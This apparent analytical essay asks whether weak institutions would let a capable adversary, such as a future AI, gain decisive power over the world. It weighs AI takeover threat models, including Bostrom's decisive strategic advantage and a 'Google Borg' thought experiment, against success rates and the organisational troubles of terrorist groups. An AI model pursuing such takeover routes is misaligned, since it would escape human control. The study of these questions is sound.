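# Why capable human adversaries have not turned weak institutions into decisive power

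## What is the argument, and what would count as decisive power?

Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that governments, companies and infrastructure are so poorly defended that any capable, patient and well-coordinated adversary could take control of the world, and they expect future AI systems to be adversaries of that kind. Critics reply that state hacking units, drug cartels and terrorist networks have had money, talent and hostile aims for decades, and none has come close to ruling the world. The critics conclude that breaking into weak institutions must be a very different task from ruling the people who depend on them.

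### The argument in premises

Step by step, the argument from the human record runs as follows:

1. Human institutions have weak defences.
2. Capable groups with hostile aims have existed for decades.
3. If such a group needed only an adequate plan to gain control over humanity, at least one would have gained it by now.
4. None has.
5. So an adequate plan is not enough.

Few people contest the first premise. In 2021 hackers compromised an American oil pipeline, and the operator paid $5 million in bitcoin to resume operations. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on how AI could endanger humanity without exotic technology, lists this attack among many others.

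The conclusion follows logically from premises 3 and 4, and premise 4 is a fact, so the dispute is over premise 3. Weak institutions and capable enemies make premise 3 only partly plausible. Even if an adequate plan were enough to win, nobody would have won if the people able to write one didn't want to, or if the people who wanted to couldn't carry it out.

For history to bear on the claim, an observer must also be able to judge beforehand whether a plan is adequate. If "adequate" simply meant "would succeed", adequate plans would suffice by definition, and no failure could count against the claim, since it would only show that the plan had been inadequate. A plan is adequate in the sense needed here if it deals with the obstacles that competent planners could foresee and relies on people, money and technology within the group's reach.

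Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives one developed version of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). She thinks it unlikely at first sight that a superhuman AI could rapidly destroy the world, "since no other entity has ever done that". In her fuller argument, she replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard case for AI risk and finds that nearly all of it still applies. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power, and do things far beyond the ability of any individual. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future, but in fact they cause problems that other organised groups can keep in check.

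A defender of the standard case for AI risk can reply that corporations consist of humans, who restrain them, or that corporations lack the intelligence or coherence to go further. Grace anticipates this reply and answers that the case must then mention these features, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. This is a fair demand, and it moves the debate from powerful agents in general to particular questions about coordination and ability. Cartels and terrorist networks are a better test than corporations in one way, because they already break the law and accept killing. Their size makes them a worse test, though, since the largest companies have far more staff and money than any terrorist network.

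A blunter version of the argument starts from sabotage. A handful of former soldiers with ordinary equipment could leave a city without power or water, and many people have the skills, yet such attacks are rare. The puzzle is real, but it mostly concerns how many people want to do harm and can cooperate to do it. Even a successful attack would bring the saboteurs no closer to governing the city.

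### Decisive power

Decisive power here means enough advantage over all rivals combined to impose one's will on the world and keep doing so. The usual term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom meant advantages, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala's 2018 *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). The term is still in use. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents expect the first actor with superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field) to easily neutralise its opponents' defences and then maintain an unassailable world order.

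The advantage has to hold against everyone at once and has to last. An actor who had it could set up what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a higher standard, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. That is probably too strict for judging historical cases, because a ruler might rule the world for a century while vulnerable to a move that nobody happened to make.

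Bostrom distinguished the ability to dominate the world from the willingness to do it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale combines the two, arguing that an option an actor would never use hardly counts as an advantage. His example is a pathogen that kills 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might accept and a democracy would not. This definition is sensible for forecasting what states will do, but it makes the historical record harder to interpret. One candidate explanation for why nobody rules the world is that some actors could have but did not want to, and that explanation cannot be stated under Pimpale's definition.

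The United States in the early Cold War is the standard example. For a time it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Advocates of a preventive war included senior officers, but Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's general explanation of such restraint, which is that humans hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. He thinks many of the things that restrain humans would not restrain a machine.

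The American lead in atomic weapons may never have been decisive. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant argued that a quick atomic campaign against Soviet cities could have given the United States control of the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He thought losing a few more cities would have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle their disagreement, but it shows how far an enormous lead in one weapon can fall short of an advantage over all rivals combined.

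### Damage, coercion, rule over a territory, rule over the world

Discussions of takeover often run these four outcomes together, and much of the force of the low estimates of difficulty comes from doing so.

Damage, meaning death, disruption or financial loss, can be very large without bringing power. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* reports that North Korea's WannaCry virus and Russia's NotPetya operation did more than $10 billion of economic harm within six weeks in 2017. Neither state gained any authority over the people whose services it had disrupted. Even a group that killed everyone, itself included, would gain no power by doing so. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for superiority great enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more, and he notes that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's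 arsenal could start a third world war with no more than ordinary intelligence.

Coercion means forcing a government to give way on one issue, such as freeing a prisoner or withdrawing troops. The government stays in power and may arm itself against the next demand.

A group rules a territory when it collects the taxes, settles the disputes and keeps rival armed forces out. Ruling takes officials, revenue and some degree of consent, none of which a successful attack supplies by itself. Many regimes and some insurgent movements have ruled territory in places where the rest of the world was unable or unwilling to intervene.

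Rule over the world is the only one of the four that amounts to decisive power. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of it, since it may require safety from future as well as present attacks. The bar also changes over time, and a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

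### The low-bar claim and the high-bar claim

The low-bar claim is that institutions are weak enough for a capable, coordinated adversary to gain decisive power with an adequate plan. It is narrower than the dominance doctrine, and the human record bears on it more directly because the claim concerns adversaries who use roughly the tools that already exist. Someone who expects a superintelligence to win with weapons far beyond those of its rivals need not assume that institutions are weak, and the failures of cartels are not evidence against that expectation.

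Its supporters cite several kinds of evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Adam Elkus in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), observes that hackers and scammers already break into important systems, steal huge sums, and extort and blackmail people without being physically present. The essayist Gwern, quoted by Nintil, adds that a small edge can decide a competition, as when a runner wins by a fraction of a second. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that a few hundred Spaniards, with local allies, conquered American empires. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, relies on the large number of AI systems that could run at once.

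The most careful statement of the argument is a thought experiment in the Nintil essay. It starts from the question of why a company like Google is not maximally efficient. Each employee can do only a few kinds of work and cannot pass thoughts directly to the others, so the company needs meetings, managers and replacements for people who leave. As it grows, it may also acquire office politics and whistleblowers. Now suppose that all the employees could communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they liked and think a hundred times faster. According to the essay, this "Google Borg" would be enough to threaten humanity's existence given enough time, even with no new science and no more persuasive skill than the best human con artists.

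No cartel or intelligence agency has resembled the Google Borg, so their failures do not refute the claim in this form. But in this form the bar is low only for an adversary unlike any that has existed, which does not imply that weak institutions leave the world open to anyone with a good plan. The essay also gives its imagined AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, so its conclusion concerns destruction, and ruling over the living would be harder. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, leaves a similar gap. It says that an agent with a decisive edge can make checks and balances "practically irrelevant". That may well be true, but it does not show that the edge is easy to get.

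The high-bar claim is that decisive power requires far more than any human adversary has had, even against weak institutions. Part of the case for it is an estimate, discussed in the 2014 reading group, that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too high because the team would only need to overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others create it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that states would be more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than to let it plunder everyone else. He made an exception for a rapid jump in ability that took most of the world by surprise.

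Takahashi reaches a similar view from the limits of computing. Predicting rivals better helps an agent forestall them, but many prediction problems become harder so quickly as variables are added that extra computing power improves predictions only slightly. If each added variable doubles the work, a side with a thousand times as much computing power can handle only about ten more variables, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A slight lead in prediction is therefore not enough for decisive power, though Takahashi allows that a lucky lead could become permanent if the leader exploited it before others caught up.

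Elkus argues in The New Atlantis that the difficulty is other people. His example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin had dictatorial control over a major state, but he planned the invasion largely alone, and every layer of informants, spies and officers beneath him had reason to report what he wanted to hear. As a result, he misjudged whether Ukraine would fight. The AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the related point in the magazine *Noema* that an AI depends on humans for its power plants, chips and supply chains, and that each step towards independence gives people a chance to intervene.

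Elkus's example supports the high-bar claim less firmly than it seems to. If false reports from subordinates ruined the plan, a low-bar advocate can reply that the plan lacked good coordination, which the low-bar claim assumes. Elkus does not think that human unpredictability decisively refutes the scenarios he criticises.

### Six possible explanations

Premise 3 fails if something other than a high bar accounts for the absence of a winner. The candidates are these:

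a. No wish to rule. Most groups want money, revenge, a homeland or influence over a neighbour. Grace observes that taking over the universe would be "super duper duper expensive and hard", so that for almost any human goal it is not worth considering. That ties the wish to the price: people may not want world power because they can see what it would cost, and then a lack of ambition is itself weak evidence of a high bar.

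b. Too few people. A group may have an excellent plan and nowhere near enough members to carry it out or to govern afterwards.

c. Poor coordination. Members quarrel, defect, misreport and inform on each other, and the precautions that hide a group from the police also slow it down.

d. No access. A group can be large and disciplined and still lack the weapons, offices or trusted positions from which a state can be taken. The Blavatnik School of Government counts limited access among the reasons why cyberspace has seen no global catastrophe, since the most damaging operations take years of preparation, skilled people and first-rate covert infrastructure.

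e. Opposing coalitions. A threatened state can find allies, and the more an adversary wins, the more enemies it has. A high-bar advocate would count this as part of the bar. It deserves separate treatment, because it allows each institution to be as weak as premise 1 supposes while the combined response remains strong.

f. A high bar. The groups wanted power, had the means that a reasonable planner would ask for, tried, and failed because the task needs much more.

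Several of these can be true of different groups at the same time. In the Blavatnik School of Government's account of hacking, for example, states such as China have the strongest tools but weigh the consequences before using them, while nihilistic terrorist groups have long wanted such tools and never acquired them. If few groups have had both the ability and the ambition to gain decisive power, then history contains very few attempts, meaning sustained efforts with real resources. In that case, the long list of capable adversaries who never ruled the world would be weak evidence of how hard it is to do.

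## How often do violent groups achieve their aims?

Political scientists' estimates of how often armed groups achieve their aims range from a few per cent to about half. Most of the variation comes from which groups they include and how much a group must gain to count as successful. The studies also show how success varies with a group's size and the breadth of its aims, which helps in judging whether capable adversaries fell short of decisive power because they had too few people or because the task is too hard.

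### Two counts

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Between them, the groups had 42 self-defined policy objectives, such as a Basque state or the end of clerical rule in Iran. Abrahms graded each outcome as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success, and counted total and partial successes as achieved. By that rule, the groups had achieved three of the 42 objectives, or 7%. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, achieved two of them by driving foreign peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out of the south in 2000. The third belongs to the Tamil Tigers, who controlled the northern and eastern coast of Sri Lanka from 1990 but never won a state.

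These rules favour the groups. Abrahms credited terrorism with every success, even where a peace process may have contributed, and he did not mark a group down for provoking a harmful response. Still, 7% is far below the 34% success rate that the leading study found for economic sanctions, which specialists regard as a weak tool. The choice of sample, however, works against the groups, because all 28 were still active after 2001 and a group that had won everything it wanted would normally have stopped fighting. For example, the sample could not have included the National Liberation Front, which fought France until Algeria became independent in 1962.

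The other main count looks at groups that did stop. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, compiled 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and identified the main reason why each one ended. In 2006, 244 were still active. Another 136 had splintered, with their members carrying on the violence elsewhere. That left 268 groups that had ended for good:

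- 114 (43%) turned to politics, through a peace settlement or by giving up violence on their own;
- 107 (40%) collapsed because police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members;
- 27 (10%) ended in victory;
- 20 (7%) fell to military force.

A group counts as victorious here if its aim came about, whether or not the group caused it. For example, several groups that wanted an independent Armenia disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, though they had played no part in the collapse. Jones and Libicki judge that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the victories, so the 10% figure overstates how often violence succeeds.

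The 43% is harder to interpret because it mixes very different endings. The Mozambican rebel group RENAMO signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in the national assembly two years later. Gracchus Babeuf, a small French group, carried out several attacks in 1990 and 1991 to protest against the Gulf War, and then gave up terrorism. RENAMO gained a share of power and Gracchus Babeuf apparently gained nothing, yet both count as political endings. The share of groups that got something substantial must therefore lie between 10% and 53%.

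### Larger groups win more often

Nearly two-thirds of the 648 terrorist groups in the RAND data had fewer than 100 members, and only 30 ever had more than 10,000. More than 25% of those 30 won, while groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely did. Easier aims do not explain the large groups' higher success rate, since about half of them sought to replace a government, whereas almost 30% of the groups with fewer than 100 members wanted only a change of policy.

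The ways groups end suggest that size helps them survive and negotiate. Police work was quite effective against groups of fewer than 1,000 members but almost never against larger ones. Police can imprison every member of a group of a few dozen within a year, but an organisation of several thousand can replace the members it loses. Armies did better against the large groups but ended only about 10% of them. The most common outcome for large groups was a negotiated place in politics.

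These results support the explanation that human adversaries lacked scale, but less strongly than they appear to, partly because the samples are small (a quarter of 30 groups is about eight). Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Peak size alone accounted for 32% of the variation in Jones and Libicki's outcome scores, and adding every other factor they measured (ideology, income, regime type and goals) raised this only to 34%. However, they warn that while larger groups last longer on average, groups that last longer have also had more time to recruit. The same problem applies to victory. A popular cause attracts recruits and also makes a government more willing to yield, and people may join a movement because it already looks likely to win. If so, giving an unpopular group another 10,000 members would help it much less than the raw comparison suggests.

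Even among the very large groups, most did not win, although they were fighting for only one country or part of one. Ten thousand fighters in a country of ten million people are one inhabitant in a thousand, and the same share of the world's population would be about eight million. No group in the data was close to that size, so the data cannot show whether success would keep rising with size or level off.

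### Broad aims fail

Jones and Libicki ranked groups' goals from narrowest to broadest: keeping the status quo, changing a policy, gaining territory, replacing a government, "empire" and social revolution. Empire means overthrowing several governments and replacing them with a single authority, such as a caliphate. No group that sought empire or social revolution won after 1968.

Abrahms found the same pattern with a simpler division. Groups succeeded in three of the eight cases where they wanted territory, and failed in all 22 where they wanted to destroy or transform the society they attacked. The 22 exclude three cases of the second kind that he graded as limited successes. In these, the FARC guerrillas wanted peasant rule in Colombia, and Hamas and Islamic Jihad each wanted a state in the whole of historic Palestine.

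The usual explanation is that a government can bargain over a single issue but not over its own abolition. Giving way on one issue leaves it in power, so it may prefer to concede if the violence becomes painful enough. Narrower groups sometimes win concessions this way, but a group that wants to rule everybody has nothing to negotiate and would have to take power by force. Most of these groups used violence to coerce governments, not to replace them directly, so their record is better evidence about how well coercion works than about how well groups can seize power.

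A success rate of zero in a small sample is also uncertain. If 22 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 13%. RAND's finding that no religious group won is even less certain. Of the 45 religious groups that ended, 26 splintered, which leaves 19 complete endings. If religious groups won at the overall rate of 10%, one would expect about two victories among 19, and none about one time in seven. Jones and Libicki nevertheless relied on this finding when they put al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government at close to zero. After the period their data cover, the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 and Islamist-led rebels took Damascus in 2024. Religious movements can evidently win states, but winning one state is much less than winning several at once.

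### Does attacking civilians ruin a group's chances?

Abrahms thinks the choice of target matters more than the aim. By a count of his list, groups that mostly attacked soldiers, diplomats and police achieved three of their 14 objectives, while groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28. He explains this with experiments in social psychology, which suggest that observers infer a person's goal from the consequences of what the person does. He argues that when bombs kill civilians, the public concludes that the bombers want to destroy its society, whatever they demand, and that a government will not make concessions to people who want that. He applies this to Russia after the apartment bombings of 1999, the United States after 11 September 2001, and Israel during the first Palestinian uprising.

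The explanation based on targets is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. Only two groups succeeded, and both were among the nine that mostly attacked military targets. If the two had been picked at random from all 28 groups, both would have been among those nine about one time in ten. All three of their successes also involved modest, territorial aims, so the figures cannot separate the effect of a modest aim from the effect of attacking military targets. Jones and Libicki think the breadth of a group's aims is the better explanation, and say their results count against the one based on targets.

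Civil wars offer a better comparison, because some rebels use terrorism and others don't. Virginia Page Fortna compared the two groups, and Slate (2015) reports that in her data the rebels who avoided terrorism won about 20% of the time. Those who used it won less often, reached negotiated outcomes far less often, and tended to get fewer concessions when they did reach one. Fortna acknowledges that some arguable successes, such as the French withdrawal from Algeria, lie outside her data. The African National Congress bombed civilian targets in the 1980s and achieved nearly all its aims when apartheid ended.

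An obvious objection is that groups may turn to terrorism because they are too weak to fight an army, and would have lost anyway. Peter Krause made a version of this argument in 2013, claiming that the disagreement about whether terrorism works disappears once one accounts for membership. Abrahms (2013) replied by citing studies, including one he published in 2012, that control for a group's size, age and outside support and still find that terrorism lowers the odds of a deal. He also cited evidence that attacks on civilians raise support for hardline parties such as Likud in Israel, and laboratory experiments with similar results.

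Controlling for membership answers much of Krause's objection, but not all of it, because groups can be weak in other ways, such as having a cause that few people share. The findings also conflict. Jakana Thomas's work on African civil wars found that violence does win concessions from governments, though concessions fall short of victory.

The dispute matters less for the larger question than for counterterrorism policy. Krause attributes the groups' failure to their small size, and Abrahms attributes it partly to a bad method. Among the rebels Fortna studied, those who avoided that method still failed about four times in five. This weakens one possible defense of the low-bar claim, that a more competent adversary with an adequate plan would have avoided the method.

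### How the definition moves the number

The political scientist Robert Pape reported a success rate of about 50% for suicide terrorism between 1980 and 2003, several times higher than the other counts. He counted a campaign as a success if it was associated with a significant policy change by the state it attacked, and six of 11 campaigns met that test. Abrahms objects that ten of the 11 targeted just three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey, and that Pape credited groups with gains far short of their main aims. For example, Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose steeply in the same period. Both counts may be correct, because Pape measured whether terrorists gain anything at all, while Abrahms measured whether they achieve their stated aims.

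The definition of a terrorist group matters as much. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, describes how scholars' definitions vary. Some count any organisation that has ever used terrorism, including large guerrilla armies. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who has studied how terrorist campaigns end, counts only groups that rely mainly on terrorism. Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca and Luis de la Calle count only groups that control no territory, so a group that begins to succeed by governing a province no longer qualifies.

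Abrahms wrote that success rates in later counts by Cronin and RAND were even lower than his 7%. For RAND, this is true only if its 27 victories are divided by all 648 groups, which gives 4% but treats every active or splintered group as a failure. Among the groups that ended for good, the rate is 10%. The table lists the rates, some of them calculated from the published counts.

| Source | What counts as success | Among which cases | Rate |
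|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | The aim came about | All 648 groups | 4% |
| Abrahms | Aim fully or partly achieved | 42 objectives | 7% |
| Jones and Libicki | The aim came about | 268 groups that ended for good | 10% |
| Abrahms | Limited successes included | 42 objectives | 17% |
| Fortna, in Slate | Victory in a civil war | Rebels who did not use terrorism | About 20% |
| Jones and Libicki | The aim came about | Groups that fought an insurgency | 25% |
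| Pape, in Abrahms | Significant change of policy | 11 suicide campaigns | About half |
| Jones and Libicki | The aim came about, or the group turned to politics | 268 groups that ended for good | 53% |

Krause argued that groups also want to gain supporters, outdo their rivals and survive, so an attack that wins no concession can still serve the people who ordered it. *How Terrorism Ends* (2010), a Middle East Quarterly review of Cronin's book of the same name, describes a related split among scholars over whether people join terrorist groups mainly for political results or for excitement and comradeship. To the extent that the second view is right, a low success rate partly reflects how little some members cared about the stated aim, and is weaker evidence of how hard the aim was to achieve.

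These figures cannot give a rate for taking over the world, because no group in the samples came close to trying. The three successes on Abrahms's list involved parts of two small countries and left every opposing government in office. Even the most favourable rate for outright victory, about one in four, applies to groups fighting a single state. If a group had that chance in each country and the contests were independent, it would win ten in a row less than once in a million tries. In practice the contests would affect one another, since a first conquest brings soldiers and revenue but also alarms the neighbours. For groups of the kind scholars have counted, the local rates are best treated as an upper limit on the odds of gaining decisive power, and the data are not enough to tell how far below that limit the true odds lie.

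## Why have terrorist networks with global ambitions stayed far from power?

In the RAND data, no group that wanted to replace several governments with a single authority won after 1968, but the counts do little to explain why. Al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had wider aims than almost any other terrorist group. Each had money, recruits and a safe place to work, and each lost most of what it had built within five years of its greatest success.

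### Al-Qaeda, Islamic State and Aum Shinrikyo

Osama bin Laden founded al-Qaeda in 1988 among Arab volunteers who had gone to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. He wanted a caliphate, a single Islamic state across the Muslim world, and from 1998 he urged his followers to attack the United States before their own governments. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, protected the group while it ran a leadership council, training camps, and committees for military affairs, finance, religion and publicity. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, cited intelligence estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 people trained in the camps between 1996 and September 2001, and that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year. It probably had only hundreds of sworn members.

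On 11 September 2001, 19 al-Qaeda men killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. The US-led invasion of Afghanistan drove the Taliban from power by December and, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Cracks in the Jihad*, all but destroyed al-Qaeda's core organisation there.

Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and the two split in early 2014. That June, Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, and proclaimed a caliphate, claiming the obedience of all Muslims. At its height it ruled about eight million people in Iraq and Syria. The CIA estimated in September 2014 that it had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters, and researchers at King's College London later put its income that year at up to $1.9 billion, much of it from taxes, oil and looting. In 2015 The Christian Science Monitor's *How big a threat are the world's jihadi groups?* described the group's committees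 for administration, military operations, the media and Islamic law, and noted that it depended less than al-Qaeda on donors in the Persian Gulf. It lost Mosul in July 2017, its Syrian capital Raqqa that October, and its last village in March 2019.

No other terrorist group has been as rich as Islamic State, yet its $1.9 billion was only about a thousandth of the world's military spending in 2014. Even by the CIA's higher estimate, it had about one fighter for every 600 full-time soldiers in the world's armies.

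Aum Shinrikyo began as a religious movement in Japan in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Aum had to bring on an apocalyptic war, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the cult turned to violence after failing to win election to the Japanese parliament, and then sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for causing earthquakes. It may have had 40,000 followers worldwide, most of whom knew nothing of the weapons. Estimates of its wealth run from several hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion, but nobody has established its annual income.

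In March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands, but it brought the group no closer to ruling Japan or the world it expected to emerge after a coming war. Police arrested its leader, Shoko Asahara, and most of his inner circle within months. The organisation split in two in 2007, and by 2008 membership was about 1,500.

### The secrecy-control trade-off

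Members of a terrorist group don't all want the same things, and a leader who tries to control them has to communicate with them, check on them and keep records of what they did, all of which leaves evidence for the police. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examined how this problem shapes the way groups organise themselves. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) sets out the logic in detail.

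One reason terrorist networks have stayed far from power is that their leaders have to delegate. A leader in hiding cannot carry out every operation himself, so he hands money and responsibility to others, who may be greedier, lazier or more violent than he would like. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to a senior colleague who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt. The colleague had spent 40,000 on the tickets and kept the rest, claiming that he was entitled to it, and had not given the accountant a voucher.

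The leader also cannot easily tell a dishonest subordinate from an unlucky one. Secret operations fail for many reasons, including chance, so one failure shows little about how hard someone tried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a diligent operative succeeds 60% of the time and a slacker 30%, and that the leader initially considers an operative equally likely to be either. After one failure, the probability that the operative is a slacker rises only from 50% to 64%. After five failures in a row, it is 94%. The leader therefore needs someone to keep a record of each operative's results.

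A legitimate employer could dismiss a middleman who kept money meant for the job and hire another. A terrorist leader has few candidates, since few people will join even a popular terrorist cause, and every new recruit might be an informer. Shapiro and Siegel use a mathematical model to show how much this matters. In the model, a boss gives a middleman a fixed sum, *w*, for an attack. The middleman passes on an amount, *a*, and keeps the rest, *w* − *a*. The more he passes on, the likelier the attack is to succeed.

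If a boss has an endless supply of equally good middlemen, his best policy is to keep a man who succeeds and never again use one who fails, because the fear of losing the job discourages theft. But if there are only two middlemen and one is better, the boss will be tempted to take the better man back straight after a failure. The better man knows this, so the threat of dismissal means little to him. The threat becomes credible only when both sides remember the past, because then a boss who takes him back too early also loses his good behaviour in future. A sensible boss will therefore sometimes use a man he knows to be worse, only to discipline the better one. The model thus explains why groups with so much to lose keep unreliable people.

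Groups also have to remember past offences after their leaders die or go to prison, because a successor who doesn't know about an offence cannot punish it. They therefore keep written records, which sometimes do them great harm when police find them. In 1986 French police found a large store of documents from the Basque group ETA in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to carry out damaging raids. When the French arrested one of ETA's top leaders a year later, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

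To find out how common such habits are, Shapiro and Siegel studied 90 memoirs by members of 32 terrorist groups, the earliest active in the 1880s. Fifty-seven described serious problems caused by members' differing preferences, 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned record-keeping that could have helped a government kill or capture members. Record-keeping was probably more common than this count suggests, since memoirists have little reason to write about paperwork.

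The memoirs include only eight by jihadists, but captured papers supply some of what is missing. In October 2007 American-led forces took 109 documents in a raid near Sinjar, on Iraq's border with Syria. They belonged to the Islamic State of Iraq, the direct forerunner of the group that captured Mosul seven years later. They included 44 pledges signed by fighters, 43 reports on staff, equipment and money, and ten receipts. Anyone who received money had to sign for it, then sign again to show how he had spent it. In one memo, managers ordered local leaders to send in all their information every week and to keep none of it themselves because of the security risk.

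The financial reports became more frequent and detailed over time. One from late 2006 covered two months and grouped spending under broad headings, while one from early 2007 covered fifteen days and listed each payment by recipient and purpose. The leaders had reason to want this control, because theft and indiscriminate violence were costing them local support. In December 2004 their predecessors had publicly disowned, by name, men who had joined in mugging and looting. Shapiro and Siegel warn that the Sinjar papers aren't a random sample and that the managers who produced them may have been unusually inclined to keep records. Even so, for about a year these managers put control ahead of safety, although their enemy was very good at exploiting captured documents.

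The low-bar claim assumes an adversary that is both hidden and well coordinated. Human groups have found it hard to be both, even with good leaders, because better supervision takes more messages and records, which make a group harder to hide. The trade-off is weaker when members share the leader's aims and can be trusted to act on them, because they need less supervision. None of the three groups had members like that, even though all of them recruited among people willing to die.

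### Why loose networks did not solve the problem

A terrorist group can avoid paperwork by giving up central control. In *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that organising as a network helps a covert group survive but makes it much worse at acting together. They define a network as people who cooperate repeatedly with no authority over them to settle disputes. After 2001 many analysts had thought that loose networks made terrorists more dangerous, because independent cells have no headquarters to bomb and can grow wherever they find sympathisers.

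Terrorist networks have trouble growing because they depend on personal trust. Members cannot take a dispute to court or to a boss, so they recruit people they already know. About 70% of recruits in a sample from the Italian Red Brigades had a friend in the organisation, and at least 75% of a sample of jihadists had earlier ties of family or friendship to other members. Members soon run out of people they know. The network can instead join with other groups, but this brings in those groups' quarrels. In 1980 several Egyptian Islamist groups agreed to coordinate, and the following year members of the coalition assassinated President Anwar Sadat. Its leaders had disagreed about whether to strike, and the plotters told some of them only hours beforehand to prevent leaks. The authorities took only days to put down the uprising that followed and tried more than 300 members, and the coalition broke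 into rival factions.

Networks decide slowly when every member has a say and nobody can make the final decision. By the early 1880s the Berlin police had infiltrated the German anarchists, and the authorities kept arresting the couriers who smuggled a banned newspaper into the country. An anarchist in London proposed handing the smuggling to a small committee of trusted people. Rivals on the continent objected that a single centre in London would be easier to attack. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, and the arrests continued. Cells that act without waiting for agreement can disrupt each other's plans. In October 1970 one cell of the Quebec Liberation Front kidnapped a British diplomat, and another cell, which knew little about the plan, seized a provincial minister. The first cell offered to free both hostages in return for two concessions, while the second insisted on all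 of the movement's demands. The movement lost its popular support because the minister was killed.

Networks also learn poorly. For safety, cells know little about each other, so they cannot learn from each other's mistakes, and written lessons carry the same risk as ETA's chart. According to one account, bin Laden realised in 2001 that American forces were listening to his satellite phone and used this to mislead them. Three years later, militants in Britain were still so careless that the London authorities could tap more than 100 phone lines in a single investigation.

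Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones find the same weaknesses in al-Qaeda, which did its greatest damage while it was fairly hierarchical. Its top leaders closely supervised the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of September 2001. After al-Qaeda lost Afghanistan, local groups increasingly acted on their own, often with little training. One man whom al-Qaeda had rejected for a suicide mission planned an operation himself, was caught in Morocco, and gave the police sensitive information about the wider organisation.

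Their evidence is limited because they chose well-known cases and did not count how often networks and hierarchies fail. One of their examples of a successful hierarchy, the Shining Path in Peru, fell apart after police captured its leader in 1992, so central control had a fatal weakness too. Al-Qaeda, another of their examples, lost its hierarchy and its territory in the same few weeks, and either loss could explain the poorer attacks that followed. I think the loss of territory mattered more. Islamic State could run an open bureaucracy in Mosul because its enemies' police were gone, but everything it ran openly was also a target for their air forces.

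### What happens after the attack

Lists of weak defences describe states when few people expect an attack. Before September 2001 the United States knew about al-Qaeda's camps, but its main military response had been a single round of missile strikes in 1998. Within a day of the attacks, NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause for the first time. On 28 September the UN Security Council required every member state to make financing terrorism a crime. American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks, and the Taliban abandoned Kabul in mid-November. By 2011 about 130,000 foreign troops from some 50 countries were serving in Afghanistan.

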